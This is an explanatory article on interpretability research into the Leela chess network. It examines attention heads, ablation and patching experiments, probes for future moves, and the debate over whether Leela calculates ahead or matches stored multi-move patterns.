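A head's behaviour on selected examples can also mislead. Attention heads in language models often behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset, according to an article about HeadVis, a tool for visualizing heads, in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread. The description of L12H12 comes from tactical puzzles that a small network fails, so it may not apply in quiet positions.

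### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

L12H12 could move the result of a calculation to g6, but another part of the network has to compute what a rook on h4 would achieve. Jenner and colleagues suspected that a much larger group of heads, which they call piece-movement heads, does this. A "knight head" attends mostly to squares a knight's move away from the query square. "Bishop heads" attend along diagonals, and "rook heads" along ranks and files.

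The researchers found these heads by eye in attention maps from randomly chosen positions. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, a total of 78 out of 360, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They saw at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela mostly handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads. They left out kings because few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move, and pawns because different heads seem to cover a pawn's ordinary moves and its captures.

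Sorting heads by eye has limits. A head can match a piece's movement in the positions someone examines but not in others, like the head in the BT4 network that treated a knight as if it could move like a bishop. Piece-movement heads also have many uses unrelated to looking ahead. A network needs information about which pieces attack which squares just to find a legal capture or detect a threat to its queen.

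### Hiding what the rook would do

To test whether the piece-movement heads also help with future moves, the researchers tried to hide the consequences of the third move without hiding the move itself.

In the knight puzzle, the third move takes the rook from d4 to h4. The ablation would apply to the 29 rook heads. In each head, it would set to zero every weight that has h4 as its key, except the one that carries information from h4 to d4. That is 63 weights per head, or 1,827 in total. Information could still flow from d4 to h4, because the key for that weight is d4. The network could thus still connect the rook with the square it might move to, but these heads could no longer carry information from h4 to other squares along the rook's lines, including toward the Black king on h8.

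If the third move were a knight move, the ablation would use the 22 knight heads instead.

The knight puzzle illustrates the method but was not used in the measurements, because it ends with mate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues measured only puzzles whose line continues past that move, so that there was still something to work out after it. These puzzles are a minority, since most Lichess lines contain only two moves by the player.

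This ablation reduced the log odds of the top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while ablating the single weight in L12H12 did so in just over a tenth. These percentages don't show which mechanism is more important, because this ablation removes far more than a single weight and the two experiments used different sets of puzzles.

The researchers ran two controls:

- **Other piece types.** They blocked the flow of information in the heads for the other kinds of piece. For a rook move, that means the bishop and knight heads.
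- **A random square.** They blocked the flow on a randomly chosen square in place of the third-move target.

Both controls had little effect. The control with other piece types is more convincing because there are 49 bishop and knight heads and only 29 rook heads, so ablating all 49 would remove more weights than the main ablation does. The imbalance is similar for bishop and knight moves. Information about the third-move target therefore seems to matter mainly when it travels along the lines of the piece that would stand there, as expected if the heads help compute what that piece could do next.

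The random square is an easier comparison because many squares are irrelevant to a given combination, and blocking one of them should do little harm however Leela works. A harder test would use another square the same rook could reach, or one that matters for a different reason, such as g8, the escape square that White's queen covers.

The ablation also blocks all the destinations at once, so it does not show which flow was important. In the knight puzzle, the flow from h4 to h8 might matter most, because the rook would give check along that line. Black's pawn is still on h7, between the two squares, when Leela chooses its move, so a head that stopped at every obstacle on the current board would not connect them. The averages don't show whether rook heads take account of a pawn that is about to leave the file. Knowing this would help a lot in judging whether Leela works out the later position.

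### Forward and backward in time

Jenner and colleagues summarize these results by saying that some heads move information "forward in time" and L12H12 moves it "backward in time", where time means the order of moves in the game. On this account, piece-movement heads work forward from the third move to its consequences, and L12H12 carries information about the outcome back to the first move.

The experiments directly measure how information flows between squares on one unchanging board. In layer 12, information passes from h4 to g6, and without it Leela may become less likely to play the knight move. On the board that Leela receives, h4 is just a square that a rook could move to. The researchers link it to the future because they know the solution, in which the rook later moves there.

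The experiments don't establish the order of the steps either. If Leela first computes what the rook would do on h4 and then sends the result to g6, the piece-movement heads should matter mainly before layer 12. But these heads occur throughout the network, and the reported ablation doesn't separate early layers from late ones. Repeating the ablation separately for the layers before and after L12H12 would test this order.

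The attention weights also don't reveal what the information is. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an independent blog post about the research, points out that they show which information a head selects, not what the head computes from it. It therefore remains as unclear what h4 stores as it was after the patching experiments. A learned multi-move pattern for the sacrifice would also have to combine facts about h4 and g6, and an attention head would be the natural way to do that.

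The results still put some limits on what such patterns could look like. L12H12 often connects the third-move target to the first-move target, whether the third-move target is h4, as in one puzzle, or another square, such as c7. The piece-movement heads also work across the whole board. If Leela relies on patterns, many of them must share components, which fits poorly with a long list of separately memorized positions. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead would work, and on their conference poster they wrote only that certain heads "seem involved in look-ahead".

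### Smolgen and the choice of square

Out of 64 squares, L12H12 often gives its largest attention weight to the one where the player's move after next will land. The ablations don't show how Leela computes that weight, and most of the computation may happen before the head moves any information.

Smolgen, the module that uses the position as a whole, adds a term b to the usual match between query and key:

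eᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

Monroe and colleagues describe how a later version computes b. They call the module Geometric Attention Bias, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on training a newer Lc0 network, confirms that it is what the Lc0 code calls smolgen. The module first shortens the vectors of all 64 squares and compresses them into one summary of the board. From the summary, it computes a short list of coefficients for each head. It then uses these coefficients to mix a set of templates, each a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that training has fixed and that all layers share:

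bᵢⱼ = Σₘ cₘ Tₘ(i, j)

The coefficients c change with the position and the head, while the templates T stay the same.

The network adds the two terms before the softmax, so an attention map shows their combined result but not how much each contributed. Suppose the query–key match gives the other 63 squares equal scores and h4 a score 4 points higher. The weight on h4 is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 63), or about 0.46. If smolgen adds another 2 points for h4 alone, the weight rises to about 0.87.

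Monroe and colleagues separated the two terms in Maia-3 using 30,000 positions. They measured how similar a query square's scores for all the key squares were from one position to another, and how similar different query squares' scores were within the same position.

| Average correlation | Query–key term | Geometric Attention Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.230 | 0.770 |
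| Different query squares, same position | 0.816 | 0.005 |

The bias depends mostly on where the query square is, and the query–key term mostly on what is happening on the board. In one example, the query square is c1, where White has a rook. The query–key term favours important pieces anywhere on the board, and the bias favours squares a rook's move away. Together they direct attention to a pinned knight on c5.

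If smolgen and the query–key term play the same roles in T82 as in Maia-3, the regular shapes of T82's piece-movement heads may come largely from smolgen. These shapes would then reflect a general geometry of rook or knight moves, which the network applies to whatever the query–key term marks as important. But Maia-3 has a different training goal, and nobody has reported the same measurement for T82.

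Smolgen also complicates the experiment with the piece-movement heads. Because it reads all 64 vectors, information on h4 can change the attention weights between other squares even when every direct weight out of h4 is zero. The ablation therefore only partly hides the consequences of the rook move. This makes the absence of an effect in some puzzles harder to interpret, but it doesn't weaken the finding of a large effect in 60% of the puzzles.

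Jenner and colleagues did not try to work out how L12H12's attention pattern arises. They found that the third-move target can be identified without smolgen, using only a match between the vectors of two squares that has the same form as the query–key term. So by the time L12H12 acts, the vectors on g6 and h4 already contain information that links the two squares.

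## Longer lines and alternative lines

The knight puzzle ends after three moves, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Their results don't show how much further ahead Leela looks or whether it represents more than one line at a time. Cruz examined both questions in the replication study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### Labelling puzzles by their target squares

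In three-move puzzles, the patching effect already varied with which moves shared a target square. Longer lines offer many more ways to share squares, and an average over all of them would hide the differences. Cruz therefore labeled each puzzle with one digit per move, based only on the squares where moves land. The first move gets a 1. Each later move gets the same digit as an earlier move if they share a target square, and otherwise the next unused digit.

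- **112** is the knight puzzle, with the targets g6, g6 and h4.
- **123** means that all three moves land on different squares. For example, a rook gives check on e8, the king steps to h7, and the queen gives mate on h5.
- **11223** contains two sacrifices on different squares. Suppose that in the knight puzzle Black could capture the rook on h4, and White then had a winning queen move to d3. The targets would be g6, g6, h4, h4 and d3.

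There are 5 possible labels for three moves, 52 for five and 877 for seven. The rules of chess exclude many of these because players can't land on their own pieces, and many of the rest have too few puzzles to analyse. For single lines, Cruz shows patching results only for sets of at least 50 puzzles.

The three-move and five-move puzzles come from the collection of about 22,500 that Jenner and colleagues assembled. Cruz says the collection's filters set limits for the small network of 5% on the player's first move and 70% on the opponent's reply, while Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%. Cruz's three-move sets also leave out lines that continue past the third move, which Jenner and colleagues included in their averages, so the numbers in the two studies aren't exactly comparable.

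### The fifth move

The fifth move is the player's third move in the line. Patching its target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most of the five-move sets. The effect is strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233.

All three sets begin with a sacrifice that the opponent accepts. In 11223, the opponent also captures the piece that makes the third move, and the player then moves to a different square. In 11234, each remaining move goes to a new square. In 11233, the player's fifth move lands on the square the opponent just moved to, usually as a capture.

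Cruz noticed that three-move puzzles follow the same order, and proposed a general rule for any three consecutive moves that begin and end with a move by the player. Letters stand for the moves' target squares, so AAC means that the first two moves land on the same square. The effect of patching the last square, C, should be largest for AAC, smaller for ABC and smallest for ACC, wherever in the line the three moves occur. The table shows how well the rule matched the results.

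| Move patched | ACC | ABC | AAC | Order of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 122 | 123 | 112 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 11122 | 11123 | 11112 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 | as predicted |
| Seventh | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 | ACC smallest, the others about equal |
| Seventh | 1123455 | 1123456 | 1123445 | ACC smallest, the others about equal |

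Cruz formed the rule from these same results, so they are not an independent test of it. Still, the agreement in the first four rows is unlikely to be luck. Three sets can come in six orders, so if the rows are independent, the probability that the other three would match the first by chance is (1/6)³, or 1 in 216.

The rule does less well for moves in the middle of a line. It predicts that the third move matters more in lines that begin with 112 than in lines that begin with 123. This was true in four comparisons, including 11234 against 12345. But the third move had about the same effect in 11223, 12223 and 12334, although these lines begin with three different patterns.

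Effects at different move depths are also hard to compare, because each puzzle has only one corrupted board, and its edit may spoil the line at any point. If the edit already prevents the third move, the target square of the fifth move may hold much the same information on both boards, and patching it will do little even if Leela relies on that square. The average effect of patching the fifth move's target therefore depends partly on how often the edits concern that move.

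### The seventh move

Seven-move puzzles are rare, so Cruz built a new collection from the full Lichess database of about 4 million puzzles. Each line had to be exactly seven moves long, and the seventh move had to land on a square that none of the player's earlier moves used. Cruz also loosened the earlier filters, allowing the small network to give the first move a probability of up to 20% and ignoring its prediction for the opponent's reply. This produced about 2,200 puzzles.

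In most of these sets, patching the seventh-move target has a small but measurable effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, and classifiers trained to predict the moves from Leela's activations support this. Cruz summarises this as processing board states "up to seven moves ahead", counting each side's moves separately. The seventh move is therefore the player's fourth, six plies after the move Leela is choosing.

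The small effect could understate how far ahead Leela looks. The filters required Leela to give at least 50% probability to the first, second and third moves, but not to the later ones. In some puzzles Leela may prefer a different continuation from the fifth move on, and then testing the seventh move of the official solution would miss lookahead along the line Leela prefers.

The seventh-move result could also overstate how far ahead Leela looks. The seventh move often captures a piece or lands near the enemy king. A square that holds an undefended rook is likely to matter to the choice of move whether or not Leela has worked out that it will take the rook three turns later. This explanation is much harder to rule out for the seventh move, where the effect is small, than for the third, where the effect was more than three times that of the strongest other square.

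As with the opponent's first reply, patching did not detect the opponent's later moves. Patching the target square of the fourth move had no significant direct effect in any set where that square was separate from the others.

### How the attention heads divide the work

L12H12, the head that connects h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle, also matters in longer lines. Cruz cut individual connections within it, as Jenner and colleagues had done. In 11223, the head carries information from the fifth-move target to the first- and third-move targets. It does less of this in 11234. In 11233, where the fifth move usually captures the piece that has just moved, the head mostly carries information from the third-move target to the first-move target, as it does in three-move puzzles.

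So the head, like the squares, seems to respond strongly to AAC, less to ABC and not to ACC. If a line contains AAC twice, as 11223 does, the later occurrence usually takes precedence. In a few seven-move sets, including 1123334 and 1123456, the head even carries a little information directly from the seventh-move target to the first-move target.

There are clear exceptions. The line 12334 ends in an AAC pattern, so L12H12 should carry information from the fifth-move target, but it carries information from the third-move target instead. In 12344, the opening 123 should produce at least a weak connection from the third move to the first, but Cruz found that the head "seems to be doing something else entirely". In 1234567, the head connects squares that Cruz could not identify.

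L12H17 hardly matters in three-move puzzles, but in several five-move sets it carries information from the third-move target to the first-move target. Its role is clearest in lines labelled 11231, which begin with a sacrifice and return to the sacrifice square on the fifth move. In these lines, Leela depends on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 connects the first- and third-move targets more weakly in sets such as 11223 and 11233.

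L12H12 is more active in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has separate mechanisms for mating positions. But mating lines also tend to consist of checks, which leave the opponent few replies, so the heads may differ in how they respond to forced play rather than to mate. Comparing mating lines with non-mating lines that contain as many checks would help distinguish these explanations.

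Cruz's description of the heads is also only approximate. According to Cruz, L12H17 works in lines that begin with an accepted sacrifice and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares. But patching this head also has a strong effect in 11222, where those two moves land on the same square, and in 12223, where the opponent does not capture on the first square.

The two layer-11 heads that matter in 111, L11H10 and L11H13, also matter in 11111. But cutting their connections between the squares of the line has little effect, so their function is unclear. No single head has a strong effect in longer lines such as 12233 and 12234, as was also the case in 122 and 123.

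The positions of the heads in the network give some evidence about the order of the calculation. If Leela traced a long line back one step at a time, information from the fifth move would first reach the third-move target and then, in a later layer, the first-move target. In 11223, two heads could do this, since L12H12 connects the fifth move to the third, and L13H3, one layer later, connects the third to the first. Cutting each connection separately and then both together would show whether Leela uses them as a relay. But L12H12 also connects the fifth move directly to the first, in the same layer where it handles the third move in shorter puzzles, so at least part of the information skips the intermediate step.

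### Puzzles with two promising lines

To find out whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gives similar probabilities to two first moves. Call the more probable line A and the other line B. A puzzle qualified under the following conditions:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves at least 30%, and then at least 70% to each of the next two moves in that line.
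- One of the lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- The small network finds the puzzle hard but is confident about the opponent's reply.
- A single edit to the board makes both first moves much less attractive to Leela.

Cruz excluded mates because Leela seems to behave differently when a mate in two is available. Only 609 of the 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. The published patching results cover four sets of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, which together make up fewer than half of the 609.

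Patching the target square of line B's first move consistently raises the odds of line A's first move, and the same holds with the lines swapped. This is unsurprising, because the policy head reads its scores from those squares. More interestingly, patching the target square of line B's third move often raises the odds of line A's first move, again with the same result when the lines are swapped. This effect seems strongest in the sets where L12H12 is most important.

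Corrupting Leela's information about where line B leads makes Leela more likely to choose line A. A network that represented only its preferred line would not respond this way in both directions.

The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to Leela's probability already being divided between the two moves. The division is also often uneven. The 30% minimum allows a split of 65% to 30%, and the two probabilities differed noticeably in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

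In a related result, cutting connections in L12H12 showed that the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant transfer between the two lines. This fits a later finding in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) that the two most probable moves in BT4, a newer Leela network, depend on largely separate internal features.

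### Positions with more than one mate

Cruz also wanted to test positions of type 112 in which two different first moves each force mate in two, but found none among the 4 million Lichess puzzles. Cruz suggests that such positions may be extremely rare and that Leela may never have encountered one in training. However, Lichess only accepts a position as a puzzle if a single move preserves the advantage, so the database would exclude these positions even if they were common.

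Cruz therefore constructed some by hand. In one, the first moves of the two mating lines land on f7 and d7, and the mating moves land on g8 and c8. Leela chose neither mate, but L12H12 still attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of these lines. After Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the head attended to these squares much more strongly. The head now also connected the two lines, from the mating square of one to the first-move square of the other.

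These cross-connections could be part of a comparison of the two mates. They could also mean that L12H12 links mating squares to promising first moves, whether or not they belong to the same line. A handful of invented positions isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In ten ordinary puzzles, the first two moves were fixed but the player could then mate in two different ways. In the example Cruz presents, L12H12 carried support from both mating squares to the first move, though its overall contribution was limited. The head seems able to work without a single chosen continuation.

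### Does Leela search?

Leela seems to represent alternatives, as search would require, at least when two moves are almost equally attractive. Search also requires comparing the alternatives, and the experiment is weaker evidence that Leela does this than it may appear.

The reason lies in the softmax, which makes all the moves share a total probability of 100%. Suppose Leela gives 45% to line A's first move, 45% to line B's and 10% to everything else. A patch on line B's third-move target now lowers the score of B's first move by 1 and changes no other score. The weight of B's move falls from 0.45 to 0.45 · e⁻¹, or about 0.17. After the softmax rescales everything, A's move has

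0.45 / (0.45 + 0.17 + 0.10) ≈ 0.63

Line A's log odds have risen by about 0.73, although the network has no new information about line A. We would expect this rise from a network that scores each first move separately and combines the scores only at the end. Reporting the raw scores as well would show whether damage to line B ever changes line A's own score.

A chess program would count as searching if it followed one line for each candidate move, evaluated the final positions and played the move with the best result, even if it compared the results only in its last step. Cruz's experiment shows that information on the third-move square supports the first move of the same line, but not that this support depends on how good the resulting position is. For example, it does not show that a line that wins a rook gets more support than one that wins a pawn, so it leaves open whether Leela compares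 outcomes as that program does.

The choice of puzzles also limits the result, because one edit had to spoil both lines, so the lines must share some condition. In the set with 71 puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both. Some pairs of lines may be two ways of carrying out the same idea, and not fully independent alternatives. The experiment also covers only moves to which Leela still gives at least 30%. A search program uses much of its computation on moves it later rejects, and Cruz has little evidence about those apart from the constructed mates.

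Jenner told Filan about an experiment that came closer to testing whether Leela compares outcomes. Jenner and colleagues set up a few puzzles with two first moves that both led to mate, and measured Leela's evaluation of the position. Disrupting one of the moves left the evaluation high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner described this as a logical "or", or a maximum, because one winning route is enough. They never published the result because they saw no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

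Search should produce a maximum over the available routes to mate, but a simple sum can give similar winning probabilities. Suppose that the log odds of winning are −3 with no route to mate, and that each route adds 5. With both routes the log odds are 7, a winning probability of 99.9%. With one route they are 2, or 88%, and with neither they are −3, or 5%. Losing one route therefore lowers the probability by 12 percentage points and losing both lowers it by 95, even though Leela has only added up evidence. In log odds, a sum falls by 5 for each route lost, while a true maximum doesn't fall until both are gone. A larger version of the pilot would need to report its results in log odds to distinguish the two.

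### One mechanism or many patterns

The dependence on shared squares can support either side of the debate about look-ahead. Cruz emphasises that the patterns are insensitive to time. AAC has a strong effect at both moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5, and L12H12 is involved in both. This suggests that Leela has learned something reusable that it applies at different depths.

The labels describe the solution, not the starting position. When Leela chooses its first move in an 11223 puzzle, neither sacrifice has happened yet. For the square of the fifth move to matter as it does, the activations must already reflect where a fairly long line leads. A network could in principle store a separate pattern for every such combination, but it would need a great many patterns, and the repeated use of one head would be a coincidence.

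The longer lines, however, strengthen the earlier suspicion that Leela has several narrower mechanisms. The network relies on different heads for different kinds of line, which suggests a set of specialised detectors, and the exceptions among the longer lines are evidence against a single simple rule. Many tactical patterns, most of them involving a sacrifice, could share L12H12.

Puzzles with different labels also differ in ways that have little to do with geometry. Lines of type 112 are mostly sacrifices, and lines of type 122 mostly end with the capture of a piece that has just moved. The sets probably also differ in how many checks they contain, how confident Leela is at the start and which edits pass the filters. Any of these differences could change the size of a patching effect. Comparing puzzles matched on these properties would show how much of the pattern remains, but some sets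 have as few as 50 puzzles, which leaves few to match.

Cruz acknowledges that the paper cannot determine whether Leela's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching", and suggests testing Leela on positions absent from the training data and on versions of chess with slightly different rules.

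## Reading future moves with probes

The patching and ablation experiments showed that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on information stored on h4, but not what that information is. To test whether the activations contain a particular fact, such as the square where the third move lands, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the fact from the activations. They record the activations for many positions and label each position with the correct answer, then train the probe on some of the positions and test it on the rest.

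If the probe succeeds, a simple calculation can extract the third move from the activations. The probe has to be simple because the board already determines that move, so a probe as powerful as a full chess engine could work it out from Leela's raw input and reveal nothing about Leela. If a simple probe can extract the move, Leela must already have done most of the computation needed to find it.

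Even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, which may be, as Cruz notes, "encoded but not necessarily used" for the final choice. For example, a probe could probably read from Leela's activations that h4 is a dark square, but that would not mean the colour of h4 affects the choice of the knight move.

To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses an Othello network that received only a list of moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to encode a different board, the network's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on that board. The equivalent test for Leela would be to alter its activations until the probe reads a different third move, and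 then check whether the first move changes accordingly. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz report such a test, so the evidence that Leela uses future moves still comes from patching and ablation.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

Jenner and colleagues based their probe on L12H12, the attention head that often connects the third-move target to the first-move target. Let r(y) be the residual-stream vector of square y. Leaving out smolgen and a constant factor, the head scores each square y as a source of information for g6 by

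score(y) = (W_Q r(g6)) · (W_K r(y))

The matrices W_Q and W_K turn vectors of 768 numbers into queries and keys of 32 numbers. The researchers could have used this score directly to predict the third move. But Leela's training did not optimise the head for that purpose, so they trained new matrices of the same shape. If t₁ and t₃ are the targets of the first and third moves, the probe's prediction is

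P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U r(y)) · (V r(t₁)) + c ]

Here V serves as the query matrix, U serves as the key matrix, and c is a learned bias. The formula is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the vector of g6 with the vectors of all 64 squares, and its prediction is correct if h4 gets the highest score.

A second step finds s₃, the square where the moving piece starts. It uses the same form with new matrices:

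P(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ (U′ r(y)) · (V′ r(t₃)) + c′ ]

The researchers trained this step on the true values of t₃. In testing, it has to work from the first step's prediction.

The probe copies the structure of an attention head, which limits what it can compute for itself. Each step uses two 32 × 768 matrices, with 49,152 weights in total, while an unrestricted bilinear form would have 768 × 768, or 589,824. The probe therefore has rank 32, though Jenner and colleagues found that other ranks worked about equally well. In principle, an attention head in the next layer could also decide where to attend using anything the probe can read.

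They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles, about 15,750, and tested it on the remaining 6,750 or so. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (± 1) after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15% (± 2). Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the experiment on 23,601 solved puzzles and got 90% accuracy. They also tested puzzles where Leela would have chosen the right move if it had stopped at an intermediate layer but ends up playing another, and got up to 79%.

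Jenner and colleagues report the 92% inconsistently. Their summary gives it as the accuracy for the whole third move, but their results section gives it as the accuracy for the target square. The second reading is safer, since predicting the whole move also requires predicting the starting square.

Some of the probe's peak accuracy, after layer 12, may come from L12H12 itself. The head acts within layer 12, so by the end of that layer it may already have copied information from h4 into the vector of g6, which could make the two vectors easier to match. The accuracy after layer 11 would better indicate what information is available to the head.

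### Why the choice of puzzles matters

The probe can reach 92% accuracy only because the selected puzzles have an obvious reply and Leela solves them. If the opponent had two equally good replies, each requiring a different third move, even a perfect probe would be right only half the time. If Leela represented a line other than the listed solution, a probe that correctly read the third move of that line would be marked wrong.

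Some puzzles may be too easy for the probe. When all three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures, the square the probe must predict is the first move's target, which the experimenter has already supplied. Jenner and colleagues do not mention excluding these puzzles from the probe's data.

The probe also works in some lines where the first two moves have different targets. Sacrifices and other lines where these moves share a target make up 83% of the dataset. Even if the probe got all of those right, it would have to be right in at least (0.92 − 0.83) / 0.17, or about 53%, of the rest to reach an overall accuracy of 92%, assuming that the test puzzles have the same proportions.

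### What a stricter baseline would show

The random copy of Leela has the same architecture and receives the same board, so the probe's 15% accuracy on it shows how well the probe can do without learned chess knowledge in the network. That is well above the 1.6% expected from picking one of the 64 squares at random, perhaps because third moves often land near the enemy king. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from something Leela learned.

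But any trained chess network learns many facts about the current board, such as which pieces are undefended and where the king can escape. These facts help predict the third move even if the network has not worked out a line. The random baseline can't separate this kind of knowledge from look-ahead.

The puzzle filter offers some reassurance, but accounts of it differ. According to Jenner and colleagues, the small network had to give the third move a probability of no more than 10%, even when given the position just before that move. This would rule out third moves that are obvious to a weak player. Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues, however, say the limit applied only to the first move. In that case, many of the third moves could be easy to find once the opponent has accepted the sacrifice.

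A more demanding baseline would train the same kind of probe on a plain description of the current board and the first move. If this baseline did nearly as well as the probe on Leela's activations, there would be little reason to think that Leela's probe had found a calculated line. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, using an image-editing model they had fine-tuned to mark the best move in a picture of a chess position. They tested whether the model's activations also contained the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

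Their probe takes the vector of one square and estimates the probability that the square belongs to the future move. They scored the resulting ranking of squares by average precision, which is 100% if the right squares come first. They also removed the squares of earlier moves from the targets, so that a probe could not succeed just by finding the move the model was about to choose. The table gives the results on 3,679 test puzzles.

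| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Description of the board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before fine-tuning | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Activations after fine-tuning | 47.8% | 47.1% |

Probes on the fine-tuned model's activations beat the best baseline by 7.0 and 5.7 percentage points, so the activations do contain extra information. But for the follow-up move, the board and the first move alone account for 39 of the 45 points by which the probe beats chance. Comparing the probe only with chance would have greatly exaggerated how much the model had computed about future moves.

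These numbers can't be applied to Leela. The image model is a much weaker player, average precision differs from accuracy, and Razlighi and colleagues did not select forced lines that the model solves. Leela's advantage over such a baseline could be much larger. The size of that advantage is unknown because Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues compared their probes only with random networks.

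Even this baseline would not settle whether Leela looks ahead. A simple probe on the board description can't combine many facts at once, so Leela's activations could beat it by encoding a complex multi-move pattern. Training a larger network to predict the third move directly from the board and the first move would show how much computation the prediction requires.

### The fifth and seventh moves

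Cruz trained probes of the same bilinear type for moves further ahead, and presents the results as graphs without exact figures. One graph covers puzzles labelled 12345, in which all five moves land on different squares. The probes predict the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13. Accuracy is lower for moves further ahead, with one exception described below.

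Another graph covers the seven-move set 1123456, which begins with an accepted sacrifice. Accuracy again falls for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it is only slightly better than on the random network. For this set, accuracy generally rises through the layers and then drops sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the last layer discards information about later moves because the output heads mainly need the next move.

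The low accuracy for the seventh move could partly be due to the data. Cruz's seven-move collection has only about 2,200 puzzles across all labels, few for training a probe with tens of thousands of weights. Cruz also dropped the requirement that the opponent's first reply be obvious, so Leela may predict a different reply from the listed one. Suppose that Leela predicts the listed reply 80% of the time at each of the opponent's three turns, and that any other reply changes what follows. Leela's predicted line would then match the listed one in only about 51% of the puzzles (0.8³). The probe would seem to fail in many of the rest even if it read Leela's line perfectly.

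But the margin over the random network is so small that ordinary knowledge of the current board could also explain it, as it could explain the small patching effect for the seventh move. The seventh-move probe is therefore much weaker evidence of look-ahead than the third-move probe. A baseline that included the board and the first move would be especially useful here.

### The opponent's replies

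The probes can also read the opponent's replies (moves 2 and 4), although patching the target squares of these moves has little effect. They can do this in set 12345, where each reply has its own target square, so they can't succeed just by repeating the target square of the player's previous move.

Leela may represent the opponent's reply without using it to choose the first move. Or Leela may use the reply, but patching may fail to detect this, for instance because Leela predicts the same reply on both boards. Cruz favours the view that Leela encodes the opponent's moves less directly than its own.

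The opponent's first reply is also easy to predict by design, since even the small network had to find it. Cruz found that the random-network baseline was notably higher for the first and second moves than for later ones, and suggested that common opening patterns may explain this. A simpler explanation may be that these moves depend most directly on the current position. A probe may therefore be able to predict the second move accurately from little more than which piece can capture or how the king can leave check.

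The exception in set 12345 is the opponent's fourth move, which is harder to read than the player's fifth. Cruz takes this as a possible sign that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly or with less certainty. Another explanation is that the opponent may often have had other reasonable choices, since the filters never required either network to agree with the listed fourth move. The fifth move can still be predictable if it works against every reasonable reply, as when a queen threatens mate on a square that the opponent cannot defend.

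Running the probes on the corrupted boards would help explain why the probing and patching results don't match. If a probe finds the same reply on both the original and corrupted boards, the patch had no difference to transfer, so its small effect doesn't show whether Leela uses the reply. If the probe finds different replies and patching still has little effect, it becomes more likely that Leela either doesn't use the information on that square or has another copy elsewhere.

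## The multi-move pattern objection and tests of behaviour

The probes show that Leela's activations contain the third move, and the patches show that Leela's choice depends on the square where that move lands. In 2024 p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, accepted these measurements but disputed that they show look-ahead, arguing that a network that had only learned multi-move patterns would produce all the same results. This is the strongest published objection to the look-ahead interpretation, because larger samples or cleaner patches would not answer it.

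### The same measurements from stored patterns

p.b. set out the argument in the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper by Jenner and colleagues, using the knight puzzle. Even a network that relies on a pattern there has to check whether the rook can land safely on h4 and whether a bishop can drop back to h6 to block the check. Corrupting h4 would therefore do much the same damage as in a network that works through the moves.

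p.b. concluded that such experiments can't separate the two accounts even in principle. They establish that the network has certain information and uses it, which its success on the puzzles already implies. The dispute is over how the network obtained the information.

p.b. uses "look-ahead" for a general procedure built on two easier skills, predicting likely moves and evaluating positions. The procedure steps through the positions that the predicted moves lead to and evaluates them. Since it accepts any position as input, it should work on unusual ones too, and it needs relatively little training data. Patterns need far more, because the network has to see many versions of a combination before it knows every condition that must hold. If the training data left out one kind of combination, a pattern network would fail to find it.

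Long forced lines should help distinguish calculation from pattern recognition. Suppose a network knew 200 tactical motifs. It could chain two of them in 40,000 ways and three in 8 million, so most long combinations would be new to it. p.b. argues that only calculation can find such combinations. But the evidence of look-ahead in Leela weakens in these lines, since Cruz found only a small effect from the seventh move. A network that calculated only a few moves ahead would fail at about that depth, and so would one that relied on a large stock of patterns.

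### A test with composed problems

p.b. then looked for a way to test Leela's behaviour, and published the results in September 2024. The idea was to compare the two output heads. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value head should give White a high probability of winning. If it picks the move because similar moves worked in similar positions, it may be right without registering that White is winning.

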